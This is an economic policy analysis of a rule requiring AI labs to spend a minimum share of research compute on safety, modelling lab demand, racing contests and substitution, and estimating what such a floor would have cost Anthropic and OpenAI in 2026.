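The outcomes in the table of elasticities all have the same safety share and differ only in scale. Jensen and colleagues' model helps assess whether a larger scale is safer. In the model, more safety compute improves a lab's odds of avoiding a disaster, but higher performance may make safety harder to achieve. If a lab increases safety and capability compute in the same proportion, its odds improve only if the benefit of more safety compute outweighs any added difficulty.

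In their illustration, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute devoted to them. In the running example, one lab complies with a total of 100 units and another complies by growing to 125.3. Under their equation, the larger lab's odds are 12 percent higher if better performance doesn't make safety any harder, and 11 percent lower if safety falls by 2 percent whenever performance rises by 1 percent. If safety falls by exactly 1 percent, the two labs are equally safe and only the share matters, which is close to what Gan assumes about safety knowledge.

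In Jensen and colleagues' model, the same comparison determines whether a higher price for all compute improves safety. When the labs are identical, it does if performance grows faster with scale than safety does, because the higher price makes every lab smaller. They solved the model by computer for many sets of values and don't claim a general proof. They also acknowledge that researchers know far less about how safety improves with compute than about how performance does. Without that knowledge, it is hard to say whether meeting a floor by growing is good or bad.

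### Fixed amounts and caps

A rule could require a fixed amount of safety research, say 25 units a year, instead of a share. The lab would have to buy those units however much capability research it did, so the next unit of capability research would cost P and require no more safety research. OpenAI's 2023 pledge, read literally, was of this kind. If the lab had the money and could buy chips at the going price, it would keep its 94 units of capability research and buy 19 more units for safety, for a total of 119, whatever its demand elasticity. Capability research would shrink only if the extra purchases raised the price of chips or used up money the lab couldn't replace.

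An absolute cap on research compute has nearly the opposite effect, because it stops the lab from adding compute beyond the limit. A cap of 100 units wouldn't by itself require any safety research. Combined with a 25 percent floor, it limits capability research to 75 units, no matter how much the lab wants to do or how many chips are available. The fixed-budget assumption then holds as an upper limit because the law imposes it, but the total could still fall below the cap if e were above 1.

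The next table compares the rules for a lab with e = 0.5. Each cell gives capability units, then total units. For the fixed-amount rule, the lab's original 6 units of safety research are also treated as a fixed amount.

| Rule | Unlimited chips at the going price | h = 1 | No extra chips (h = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gets 25 percent | 84.0 / 112.0 | 80.9 / 107.8 | 75 / 100 |
| Safety gets 25 units | 94 / 119 | 88.3 / 113.3 | 75 / 100 |
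| Safety gets 25 percent, total capped at 100 | 75 / 100 | 75 / 100 | 75 / 100 |

All three rules give the same result when no more chips are available, so a short trial during a chip shortage wouldn't help much in choosing between them. They also diverge as labs grow. Suppose that without any rule the lab would have doubled its research compute to 200 units, and later to 400. A fixed requirement of 25 units of safety research would be 12.5 percent of the first total and about 6 percent of the second, hardly more than the lab would have chosen anyway. The share rule would keep capability research the same proportion below the level it would otherwise have reached. The cap would become more restrictive, holding capability research at 75 units when the lab would otherwise have used 188, and later 376.

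*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a Substack post by felipecalerof, compares caps with taxes. A cap makes the quantity of compute certain, while a tax makes the economic cost more certain. A cap is better if harm jumps once labs pass some level of compute, and a tax is better if harm grows smoothly. The tax lets the most valuable work continue and prices out the rest, but it slows companies less over time because they become willing to pay more as AI becomes more valuable. The post recommends a hard cap on each company's total research and development compute, a progressive tax below it, and a separate cap on individual training runs in case companies evade the other two.

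Like a tax, a floor lets capability research keep growing if the value of stronger models doubles, because labs would buy more compute for both safety and capability research. But a floor guarantees a minimum ratio of safety to capability compute, which neither a plain tax nor a plain cap does. A cap on all research compute would be simpler to audit because auditors wouldn't have to tell safety research from capability research, though they would still have to tell research from serving customers.

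felipecalerof also warns about pressure that builds up behind a restriction while chips and algorithms continue to improve. Once the restriction ends, labs can suddenly afford a much larger advance than before. A cap that stays fixed for years would accumulate more of this pressure than a share rule, which lets the total rise. The post therefore prefers caps that rise at a rate the government can change.

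### Where the model could mislead

The formulas assume that the elasticities are the same at every price. Fullerton and Metcalf use a similar method for small tax changes, where only the elasticities at the starting point matter, but a 25 percent floor isn't a small change. A lab might readily drop its least promising experiments and then resist further cuts, so that e started high and fell. Weyl and Fabinger deal with large taxes by averaging the pass-through rate over the whole range of the tax, and e can be averaged in a similar way here. With unlimited chips at the going price, a lab whose e was 1.5 for the first half of the price rise, measured in logs, and 0.5 for the second half would end up at 75 capability units, the same as if e had been 1 throughout.

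Using a supply elasticity also means assuming that sellers compete and take the market price as given. A dominant chip company sets its own price. Weyl and Fabinger show that a tax's effect on buyers then depends on the curvature of demand as well as its elasticity, so a single value of h can only approximate such a market.

The derivation also assumes that the lab would devote 6 percent of its compute to safety at any size. If the 6 units instead come from a team whose size doesn't depend on the rest of the company, the next capability unit costs P before the floor and P / 0.75 afterwards, a rise of 33 percent instead of 25. With unlimited chips and e = 1, capability research would then fall to 70.5 units and the total to 94. The total would stay at 100 only if e were about 0.78. So the value of e above which the floor shrinks total compute could be somewhat below 1, and for a lab with an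 e of 0.9, the total could rise or fall.

The model also leaves out customers, who use a large part of a real lab's compute and could give up some of it, and it assumes that safety research contributes nothing to capability. The AI Futures Project allows for such a contribution in its own plan, which implies that a unit of safety research advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research. At that rate, the original lab's 94 units of capability research and 6 units of safety research are together worth 95.2 units of capability research. If the lab complies while keeping its total fixed, it has the equivalent of 80, a fall of 16 percent instead of 20.

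However, if much of this benefit comes from research that other companies publish, labs might plausibly ignore the benefit when they decide how much compute to buy. In that case, a lab that kept all 94 units of capability research and raised its total to 125.3 would have the equivalent of 100.3, and the floor would have sped up capability progress. The same perverse result occurs in the fuel example, where the clean fuel still emits some carbon. It happens here only if the lab keeps more than about 89 of its 94 units, because otherwise the equivalent total doesn't exceed 95.2. That threshold corresponds to a burden ratio of about 0.23, and none of the combinations in the table comes near it.

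## How strongly labs hold on to capability compute when it costs more

Even if suppliers can deliver more chips, a floor raises a lab's total compute only when the lab's demand elasticity is below 1. Nobody has measured this elasticity for an AI lab, so the evidence on it is indirect.

How much capability compute a lab gives up when the cost rises depends on what a unit of compute is worth in each of its projects. In the running example, a 25 percent floor raises the cost of a capability unit from $10.6 million to $13.3 million. Suppose 60 of the lab's 94 units go to projects worth more than $20 million a unit, and the rest go to projects with values spread evenly between $10.6 million and $20 million a unit. The lab then drops the projects worth less than $13.3 million a unit, which cuts its capability compute by about 10 units, and its elasticity is about 0.5. If the values of all 94 units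 were spread evenly over that range, it would cut 27 units, and its elasticity would be 1.5.

A lab's demand for capability compute is inelastic if most of the compute goes to work the lab can't give up, such as a training run that customers are waiting for, and if nothing else can replace the chips. Demand is elastic if many experiments are barely worth running, or if careful planning can replace some of them. If investors expect the floor to lower returns, every project would be worth less, and the lab would cut more.

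If a floor applies to every lab and all of them slow down in the same proportion, none falls behind. This weakens the common argument that labs will pay almost anything for compute because falling behind would ruin them.

### A race in which every lab faces the floor

Economists model such a race as a contest. Suppose n equal labs compete for a prize worth V, and each lab's chance of winning is its share of all capability compute. If a unit costs k, a lab with x units out of an industry total of X expects to gain Vx/X − kx. It keeps buying until one more unit adds no more to its expected winnings than the unit costs:

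V(X − x) / X² = k

With equal labs, X is nx, so each lab buys V(n − 1) / (n²k) units and spends V(n − 1) / n², which does not depend on the unit cost k. If a unit becomes 25.3 percent more expensive, each lab buys proportionally fewer units and spends the same amount, so the elasticity is 1.

If two labs like the one in the example each spend $1 billion a year on research compute, the formula implies a prize of $4 billion. Under the floor, each lab still spends $1 billion on 100 units, but 25 now go to safety research and 75 to capability research. The burden ratio is 1, as under the fixed-budget assumption, even though both labs could have bought more.

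If every lab sets aside the same fraction of its compute for safety research, each lab's share of capability compute equals its share of total compute. The labs are then competing over total compute exactly as they were before the rule, so they have no reason to change their totals. This holds even if the labs are unequal or the price of chips isn't constant.

The floor still cuts capability research by a fifth when losing is ruinous. If the loser also forfeits $4 billion, winning is worth $8 billion more than losing, and each lab spends $2 billion instead of $1 billion, but the percentage cut is the same. High stakes explain why labs spend so much, but they don't by themselves make demand for capability compute inelastic.

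The elasticity depends mostly on two assumptions, that only relative compute matters for winning and that the prize is fixed. If the prize grew by 10 percent whenever all the labs doubled their capability compute, slowing down together would shrink the prize, and the elasticity would be about 1.16. An absolute requirement would instead lower the elasticity. If customers would pay only for a model that takes 94 units to develop, each lab would raise its total to 125.3 units, as long as the expected winnings covered the cost. How much the prize depends on absolute capability therefore affects the elasticity more than how fierce the race is.

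### When labs also worry about disaster

The simple contest leaves out danger, which Jensen and colleagues include. In their model, a lab that puts X_p units into performance and X_s units into safety achieves

- performance p = B × X_p^β
- odds of not causing a disaster s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the work is, α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A lab's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In the main version, if a disaster happens at any lab, every lab loses the prize and suffers an additional loss d. Better performance doesn't enlarge the prize.

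In this notation, they find that higher compute prices make identical labs safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Higher prices make labs reduce both safety and capability work but leave them free to choose the mix, whereas a floor sets the mix for them. A lab that chooses freely adds safety compute until another unit is no longer worth its cost to the lab, and a binding floor makes it add more than that.

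Their equations can also show what a floor would do to total compute. With two identical labs, each lab's total spending as a fraction of the prize is

Q × [β/4 + (1/2 + d)(α − θβ) / (1 + s)]

where Q is the chance that neither lab causes a disaster. The same expression holds whether labs choose their safety share or a floor sets it. The floor can therefore change spending only by making the labs safer.

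Suppose that safety and performance grow with the square root of compute, that the labs lose only the prize in a disaster, and that both would spend 6 percent of their compute on safety without a floor. These assumptions imply a disaster risk of about 6 percent before the floor. Under a 25 percent floor, each lab's total compute rises from 100 units to 100.2 if performance doesn't make safety harder, and to 103.5 if θ is 1. Capability research falls to 75.2 and 77.6 units, respectively. The total grows a little because the winner is more likely to avoid a disaster and get the prize, which gives each lab more reason to compete.

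This effect is much larger in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), where three labs race under a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Each lab has a fixed stock of compute and chooses how much of it to put into capability research. Danger is the labs' main reason to hold back. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs raise their capability share from 50 to 75 percent, which is all the compute they have left. The risk falls to 54 percent, but it would have fallen further if the labs had kept their capability share at 50 percent.

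In Gan's model, labs can do this easily because they earn nothing from serving customers. A real lab would lose revenue, so the jump to 75 percent is not a forecast. But it seems right that a manager who holds back out of fear has less reason to do so once there is more safety research. This effect would lower the elasticity of labs that take the danger seriously and have little effect on labs that ignore it.

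Gan's results also depend heavily on how much a head start is worth. In the baseline, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. If a lead counted half as much, racing labs would put only 8 percent of their compute into capability research. How strongly labs hold on to capability compute may therefore depend on how easily customers can switch to a better model released a few months later.

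### When the floor covers only some labs

A floor that covers one lab and leaves out its rival changes their relative costs. The covered lab then behaves like one for which the prize is worth 20 percent less. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives a general formula for contestants who value the prize differently. With two labs, one of which pays c times as much for capability compute, their quantities relative to the equal-cost case are

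- covered lab: 4 / (1 + c)²
- uncovered rival: 4c / (1 + c)²

When a unit of compute costs the covered lab 1.253 times what its rival pays (c = 1.253), the covered lab's capability compute falls by about 21 percent, from 94 units to 74. The rival's falls by about 1 percent because it faces a weaker opponent. The covered lab then wins 44 percent of the time instead of half. It could restore its odds by buying more compute, but it accepts the lower odds because of the higher price. Raising each lab's compute to the power 1.5 before calculating the odds makes the contest more decisive, but increases the cuts only to 22 percent for the covered lab and 3 percent for the rival.

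With three labs, the covered lab loses much more.

| | Covered labs | Uncovered labs | All capability compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs, one covered | −21% | −1% | −11% |
| Three labs, one covered | −37% | +7% | −8% |
| Three labs, two covered | −27% | +10% | −14% |
| Any number, all covered | −20% | | −20% |

The figures in the table are based on a constant chip price. In the second row, the covered lab's total falls from 100 units to about 80, and it does 20 units of safety research instead of the 25 it would do if every lab were covered. Its two rivals compete mainly with each other, and each buys more as the covered lab buys less. If the floor rose above 53 percent, the covered lab's costs would be more than double those of its rivals, and it would drop out of the race.

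In a contest of this kind, a lab with unregulated competitors does less to keep up, contrary to the common fear that it will buy whatever it needs. The fear would be justified if second place were worthless below some absolute level of capability, or if a government were willing to cover the extra cost.

Theory doesn't settle how uncovered rivals respond. In Gan's three-lab model, they slow down slightly after a large cut. When one lab reduces its capability share from 50 to 10 percent, the others go from 50 to 46 percent. A rival that is more likely to win has more to lose from a catastrophe, which can outweigh the temptation to press its advantage. After a small cut, whether rivals speed up or slow down depends on how large the winner's prize is compared with what every surviving lab keeps, and Gan's baseline is exactly at the point where they don't react. In both models, covering one lab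 has far less effect than covering all of them. In Gan's, a cut by one lab achieves 27 to 30 percent of the risk reduction from the same cut by all three.

A safety floor that covers only the leading lab may also affect safety at other labs. Jensen and colleagues found that when better performance makes safety much harder, a narrow gap between labs encourages them to skimp on safety. Subsidising the more productive lab can then be safer than subsidising its competitor. Such a floor raises the leader's relative costs and narrows the gap, so an uncovered competitor might reduce its own safety work as its chances improve.

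### Replacing chips with researchers

All these contests treat compute as the only input to research. Labs also employ people, who can choose experiments more carefully or extrapolate from smaller ones. If a lab can use more people in place of some chips, it can cut its compute without giving up as much research.

A standard formula splits the demand elasticity into two parts:

e = (1 − a) × σ + a × η

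Here a is compute's share of research spending, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of compute to labour falls when compute becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to labour. η is the percentage by which the lab cuts research as a whole when research becomes 1 percent more expensive, and it equals 1 in a contest over research. The lab in the example spends $1 billion on compute and $500 million on research staff, so a is two thirds. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) cites a similar estimate of compute's weight at OpenAI, about 0.67.

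Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ by comparing how the ratio of research compute to employees at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed with the ratio of wages to compute prices between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline estimate is 2.58, which means that labs readily substitute between compute and employees. But research on larger models may need larger experiments. When they counted experiments close to the size of each company's best model instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra employees can't substitute for such experiments at all.

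The next table applies their estimates to a 25 percent floor, assuming that a is two thirds, η is 1 and chips are available at the going price.

| Estimate | σ | Capability units | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-frontier experiments (rounded to zero) | 0 | 80.4 | 107.2 |
| Raw compute, with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | 75.6 | 100.8 |
| Raw compute, 2020 onwards | 1.49 | 72.2 | 96.3 |
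| Raw compute, baseline | 2.58 | 65.6 | 87.5 |

The floor could increase the lab's total by 7 percent or cut it by 13 percent, depending on which estimate is right. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) assumes an elasticity of 1 in its main model, and that elasticity would keep the total at 100.

Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year, and no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes, so the second estimate relies on almost no variation in the data, and they warn that it could be badly wrong. If the baseline were correctly specified, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't change the result, but it changes it completely.

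Both later co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which describes the earlier findings as inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 percent. The two figures for OpenAI may define research compute differently, but they show how uncertain this input is. If most of a lab's capability compute goes to experiments, substitution matters for nearly all of it.

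Even where people can replace chips, they may recover little of the lost speed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* calculates that if growth in compute halved while OpenAI's staff kept growing, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete would grow about 45 percent more slowly, compared with 50 percent if staff growth halved too. The calculation assumes a σ of 1 and doesn't test that value.

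Better judgement is another possible substitute for compute. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had AI models and human experts design experiments for eight machine-learning problems, while a separate AI system wrote the code. Each model and expert had 40 hours on a single H100 chip. To reach the same score, the best human needed 2.3 times as much experimental compute as the best model, Opus 5.5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Making up for a cut from 94 units to 75 would take a multiplier of only 1.25.

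Labs might not find it easy to absorb a floor this way. The problems were small and gave quick feedback. Each run used one chip and did one experiment at a time, so the multiplier measures time saved on the same hardware, and the results may not carry over to a large cluster. A lab with such a model would use it with or without a floor. Better judgement also makes each chip more productive, which could lead the lab to want more chips.

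An AI that does research also runs on chips, and Jaffe and Sherburn left the compute for its reasoning out of the 40 hours. Under a floor on all research compute, that reasoning would count as capability research and become more expensive too. Whitfill and Wu could treat labour as human because AI did little research before 2025. As AI takes over more of the work, compute's share of research spending approaches 1 and the formula reduces to η. The lab would have fewer ways to avoid the floor by substituting other inputs for compute, and estimates of σ from human researchers would become less relevant.

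### Whether past spending shows that demand is elastic

Compute has become much cheaper over the past decade, and labs now spend far more on it. If a lower price raises total spending, demand is elastic, so e seems to be above 1. In that case, a safety floor would shrink labs' total compute.

The argument assumes that nothing else changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If, for illustration, a lab's compute grew at this rate while the price per unit of compute fell by 30 percent a year, its spending would grow 2.3-fold a year. If the lower price explained all the growth in compute, e would be about 3.3, and a 25 percent floor would cut the lab's capability research from 94 units to 44. It's hard to believe that labs would give up more than half of their capability research because its cost rose by a quarter.

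More likely, labs would have wanted more compute even at a constant price because they expected larger returns. If that demand grew 2.3-fold a year in the example, e would be 1. If it grew 2.8-fold, e would be only 0.5. Such growth is plausible because better models bring in revenue that pays for more compute, and Cunningham and colleagues think this is self-evidently happening already. In the contest, labs spend more only when the prize grows, however cheap chips become. The same history is therefore consistent with a floor that raises the total, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

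*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with estimates of the returns to research. Because compute and software improved together, researchers may credit software with gains that came from compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that much of the variation in their data comes from companies scaling up their training runs. As a check, they used only the differences in labour costs that came from local wages, and got estimates of 2.77 for raw compute and 0.13 for near-frontier experiments. Because local wages change the price of researchers, this check can help show how labs substitute between researchers and chips, but it reveals little about how much labs would cut their research if all of it became more expensive.

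Measuring how strongly labs hold on to capability compute would require a change in the price of compute that was unrelated to AI's prospects, and data on what labs bought before and after. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish their yearly research spending with an index of input prices, and detailed figures on experimental compute, which would help provide the data. A pilot floor could provide the price change, but a pilot on one lab would overstate how much each lab would cut if the floor covered them all. In the three-lab contest, a lab covered alone would cut its capability compute by 37 percent, which suggests an elasticity of 2, while a floor on all three would produce a cut of 20 percent and an elasticity of 1.

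## Whether labs have the money to buy extra compute

A lab with a demand elasticity below 1 would respond to a floor by spending more, if it could. In the running example, where e = 0.5 and chips are available at the going price, its spending rises by 12 percent, and someone has to provide the extra money. Economists call a firm capital-constrained when it can't raise money for worthwhile purchases.

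A firm may struggle to finance even a purchase that would return more than it costs, because outsiders know less about the firm's prospects than its managers do. A bank can't easily tell a promising training run from a hopeless one. If it charges everyone a higher rate to cover its losses, cautious borrowers leave and reckless ones stay, so it may prefer to stop lending. Selling shares has a similar problem, because buyers suspect that managers sell when they think the price is too high. Research also makes poor collateral, since a bank can't seize much from a failed experiment. Outside money therefore costs more than a firm's own cash, and beyond some amount the firm may not get it at all.

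Suppose investors will give the lab in the example at most $1 billion a year for research compute, which buys 100 units at $10 million each. The last unit of capability research is worth $15 million to the lab and costs $10.6 million with its usual share of safety work, so the lab would buy more if it had the money. A 25 percent floor raises the cost to $13.3 million, which is still less than the unit is worth. The lab therefore keeps spending the whole $1 billion on 100 units, but now uses 25 of them for safety research. This is what the fixed-budget assumption predicts, and it happens however reluctant the lab is to give up capability compute.

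### Telling a shortage of money from a shortage of good projects

Financing constraints are difficult to detect from outside a firm, and economists have argued for decades about how to do it. In *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988) tested whether firms invest more when they have more cash coming in. A firm that can borrow freely should invest according to its opportunities, whatever its cash flow that year. They sorted 422 American manufacturers by the share of income they paid out as dividends, on the theory that a firm short of money keeps what it earns. After allowing for the firms' stock market value, a rough measure of their opportunities, an extra dollar of cash flow went with about 46 cents of extra investment among firms that paid out least, compared with 23 cents among those that paid out more.

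Kaplan and Zingales (1997), in *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?*, re-examined the 49 firms with the lowest dividends by reading their annual reports. In about 85 percent of the years they examined, the firm could have invested more. Investment followed cash flow most closely at the firms that looked least constrained, the reverse of what the earlier paper would predict.

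The cash-flow test would probably mislead for AI labs too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its spending on compute almost quadrupled. Demand for Claude, its AI model, raised revenue and also gave Anthropic a reason to buy more chips, so these figures don't show that the company had been waiting for cash. A better test would use cash that a firm gains or loses for reasons unrelated to its prospects, as when pension rules force it to make a payment.

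Reading a firm's accounts, as Kaplan and Zingales did, is more practical here, but a large cash balance doesn't prove that the firm feels free to spend it. The firm may be building up a reserve because it expects trouble raising money later.

### What a 25 percent floor would have cost Anthropic

Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed the prospectus for its initial public offering. According to figures quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors by 30 June and still had $131.7 billion, made up of $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. It had spent only about $9.4 billion more than it had earned.

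Anthropic's compute for the first half of the year cost $8.95 billion, so the money it had would have paid for more than seven years at that rate. It could clearly have afforded more. It told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more customer demand than it could serve.

Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's internal use of its own models. If safety research took 6 percent of this, it cost about $0.36 billion, and everything else cost $5.57 billion. To meet a 25 percent floor on research compute without cutting other spending, Anthropic would have had to raise the total to $7.43 billion. That is about $1.5 billion more per half-year, or 1.1 percent of its cash and short-term investments.

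Several of these inputs are uncertain. The $5.93 billion is what remains after subtracting the cost of serving customers and an upper estimate for free users, and some of the internal use may not be research. The 6 percent comes from one week in July, after the half-year had ended, and Anthropic expects its figures to shift if labs coordinate on slowing down. The calculation also assumes that additional compute would cost the average price Anthropic already pays, and it leaves out the salaries of additional safety researchers. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

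| Assumption | Extra compute cost per half-year | Share of the $131.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $1.5 billion | 1.1% |
| Safety already takes 12% of research compute | $1.0 billion | 0.8% |
| Safety takes only 3% | $1.7 billion | 1.3% |
| Additional compute costs twice the average | $3.0 billion | 2.3% |
| The 25% applies to all compute | $2.5 billion | 1.9% |
| The floor is 50% of research compute | $5.2 billion | 4.0% |

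None of these changes brings the cost close to the most Anthropic could pay. But a floor is a recurring expense, so its cost should be compared with income as well as cash. Anthropic's adjusted operating income for the same half-year, which leaves out some expenses, was $1.6 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The floor would have used nearly all of it. A company with patient investors can go years without profit, as most AI labs have, but paying for the floor is a harder decision than it seems when the cost is given as "1 percent of cash."

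The first-half figures also went out of date quickly. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $10 billion in the third quarter, which is more than in the previous two quarters together. Half of that went to compute bought under short-term commitments. If research still took two thirds of the $10 billion, the floor would have added about $1.7 billion that quarter. If all the short-term compute served customers and research took two thirds of the rest, the floor would have added about $0.8 billion.

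Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* notes that this includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion, and the floor would have cost between three fifths and slightly more than all of that.

The $5 billion purchase shows that Anthropic was able to raise its compute spending sharply within one quarter, at prices well above those of its long-term contracts. Even the higher estimate of the floor's quarterly cost is only a third of $5 billion. But Anthropic bought that compute because customers would pay to use it. Safety research brings in little revenue directly, so Anthropic might not spend as readily on it.

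### The bills still to come

Anthropic's commitments are far larger than its cash. In an amended filing in November, it reported about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

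If research keeps its two-thirds share, a 25 percent floor adds about 17 percent to Anthropic's compute spending. That would be $11.7 billion a year on $69.8 billion, and about $75 billion on the sum due by the end of 2030. These figures assume that the commitments cover all of Anthropic's compute, that it meets the floor entirely by buying more, and that safety's share would otherwise stay at 6 percent. These rough estimates show why the cost looks trivial next to the spending of early 2026 but substantial next to what Anthropic has promised to spend.

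At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year. That is slightly less than the amount due in the first 12 months, and Anthropic also has to pay staff and other costs. It can cover the gap from cash for a while, but over four years it needs its revenue to keep growing or investors to keep providing money.

Investors' willingness to fund AI labs seemed to weaken during the autumn. By 19 November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11 percent since early October. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that in early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered that to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances. After the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4 percent on 5 November, they discussed $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, and some considered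 $1.1 trillion.

The share sale went ahead anyway and raised more than any before it. Anthropic had planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but it ended up offering about 980 million at $83, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that price, the company's existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion with those it might still have to issue, for example to employees with stock options. Anthropic sold 956 million of the offered shares itself, for $79.3 billion, and existing holders sold the rest. It also sold another $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft.

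Adding this $105.3 billion to the $131.8 billion Anthropic held on 30 September gives about $237 billion, before fees and any cash it earned or spent in between. One year of the floor would cost $11.7 billion, about 5 percent of that total.

A weak share price would make further fundraising more expensive but would not make a floor unaffordable. Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, fell to $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026). To raise $11.7 billion at $83 a share, Anthropic would have to sell about 141 million new shares, or 0.8 percent of the larger share count. At $73.85, the figure would be 0.9 percent.

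Anthropic could also borrow. thezvi puts its bonds at BB+, one notch below the investment grade that cautious lenders require, and its riskier debt at a yield of around 8.5 percent. At that rate, borrowing the $11.7 billion would cost about $1 billion a year in interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNBC that he hopes the company will reach investment grade and use debt at some point, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

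If revenue stalled and investors lost interest at the same time, Anthropic would still owe hundreds of billions of dollars for compute under contracts that mostly can't be cancelled, and it couldn't pay for more. With its total compute fixed, any compute for safety would have to come from other work. Anthropic has also warned that it may not get all the capacity it has ordered if its partners can't fund their chip purchases, so even a lab with plenty of cash could depend on its suppliers' credit.

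In late 2026, though, Anthropic had enough money to meet even a high floor without cutting capability research, if it chose to.

### OpenAI's dependence on new money

OpenAI also has enormous resources, but it loses far more. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, the company's revenue rose by about half in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, while its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion. These losses exclude $2.6 billion in stock compensation. At the third-quarter rate, a year's losses would come to nearly $44 billion.

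In November OpenAI raised $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had first sought up to $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. The new money would cover about four months of losses at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI may have preferred to sell less at a disappointing price and wait for its stock market listing, which it expects in 2027, so the shortfall does not prove that it is capital-constrained. It had also raised $122 billion in March. Its adjusted losses over the next two quarters came to $21 billion, so if it received all the March money, it should still have had a lot left, unless it paid for much of its compute in advance.

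Outsiders can't calculate what a floor would cost OpenAI, as they can for Anthropic, because they lack a recent figure for OpenAI's research compute. Assuming that OpenAI spent $5 billion a quarter on it and that 6 percent went to safety, a 25 percent floor would cost another $1.3 billion a quarter and increase its third-quarter loss by about 12 percent. OpenAI could probably absorb this for a year. But it has no operating profit, so the full amount would have to come from its cash or from investors, and its losses were already testing investors' patience.

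OpenAI could do worse than the fixed-budget assumption predicts if its rivals can afford extra compute and it can't. Suppose it behaves like the constrained lab in the example, with $1 billion to spend, and richer labs respond to the floor by bidding up the price of compute by 8 percent. It can then buy 92.6 units instead of 100. Capability research gets three quarters of these, or 69.4 units, compared with 75 at the original price. A floor that applied equally to every lab would therefore favour those with the most cash.

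Chipmakers have a reason to fund labs, because some of the money they invest comes back to them as orders. Nvidia has put about $30 billion into OpenAI, and several chip companies took part in Anthropic's private share sale. Safety research runs on the same chips as other AI research, so a chipmaker might be happy to finance additional safety work that other investors regard as a waste. This makes a large lab less likely to face a hard limit on spending, though it leaves the lab dependent on its suppliers' finances and share prices.

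### Profitable parents and small developers

Google and Meta can pay for AI research out of their advertising profits, so they don't depend on outside investors as OpenAI does. They may still want outside money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Google announced plans in June 2026 to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. That seems to reflect how much Google wants to build more than any difficulty raising funds, because companies with large profits can borrow easily.

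However, a wealthy parent doesn't guarantee the research division a larger budget. If the parent's executives give the division a fixed allowance of chips for the year, the division's managers will have to cut capability research to meet a floor. OpenAI's safety team was in a similar position, because the company's leaders kept refusing its requests for more compute even though OpenAI could raise billions. But a parent's executives can change the allowance once the law makes it necessary. They would weigh the extra safety compute against other uses of the same chips. Google, for example, also rents chips to customers, and Anthropic alone has committed to spend about $121 billion with Google.

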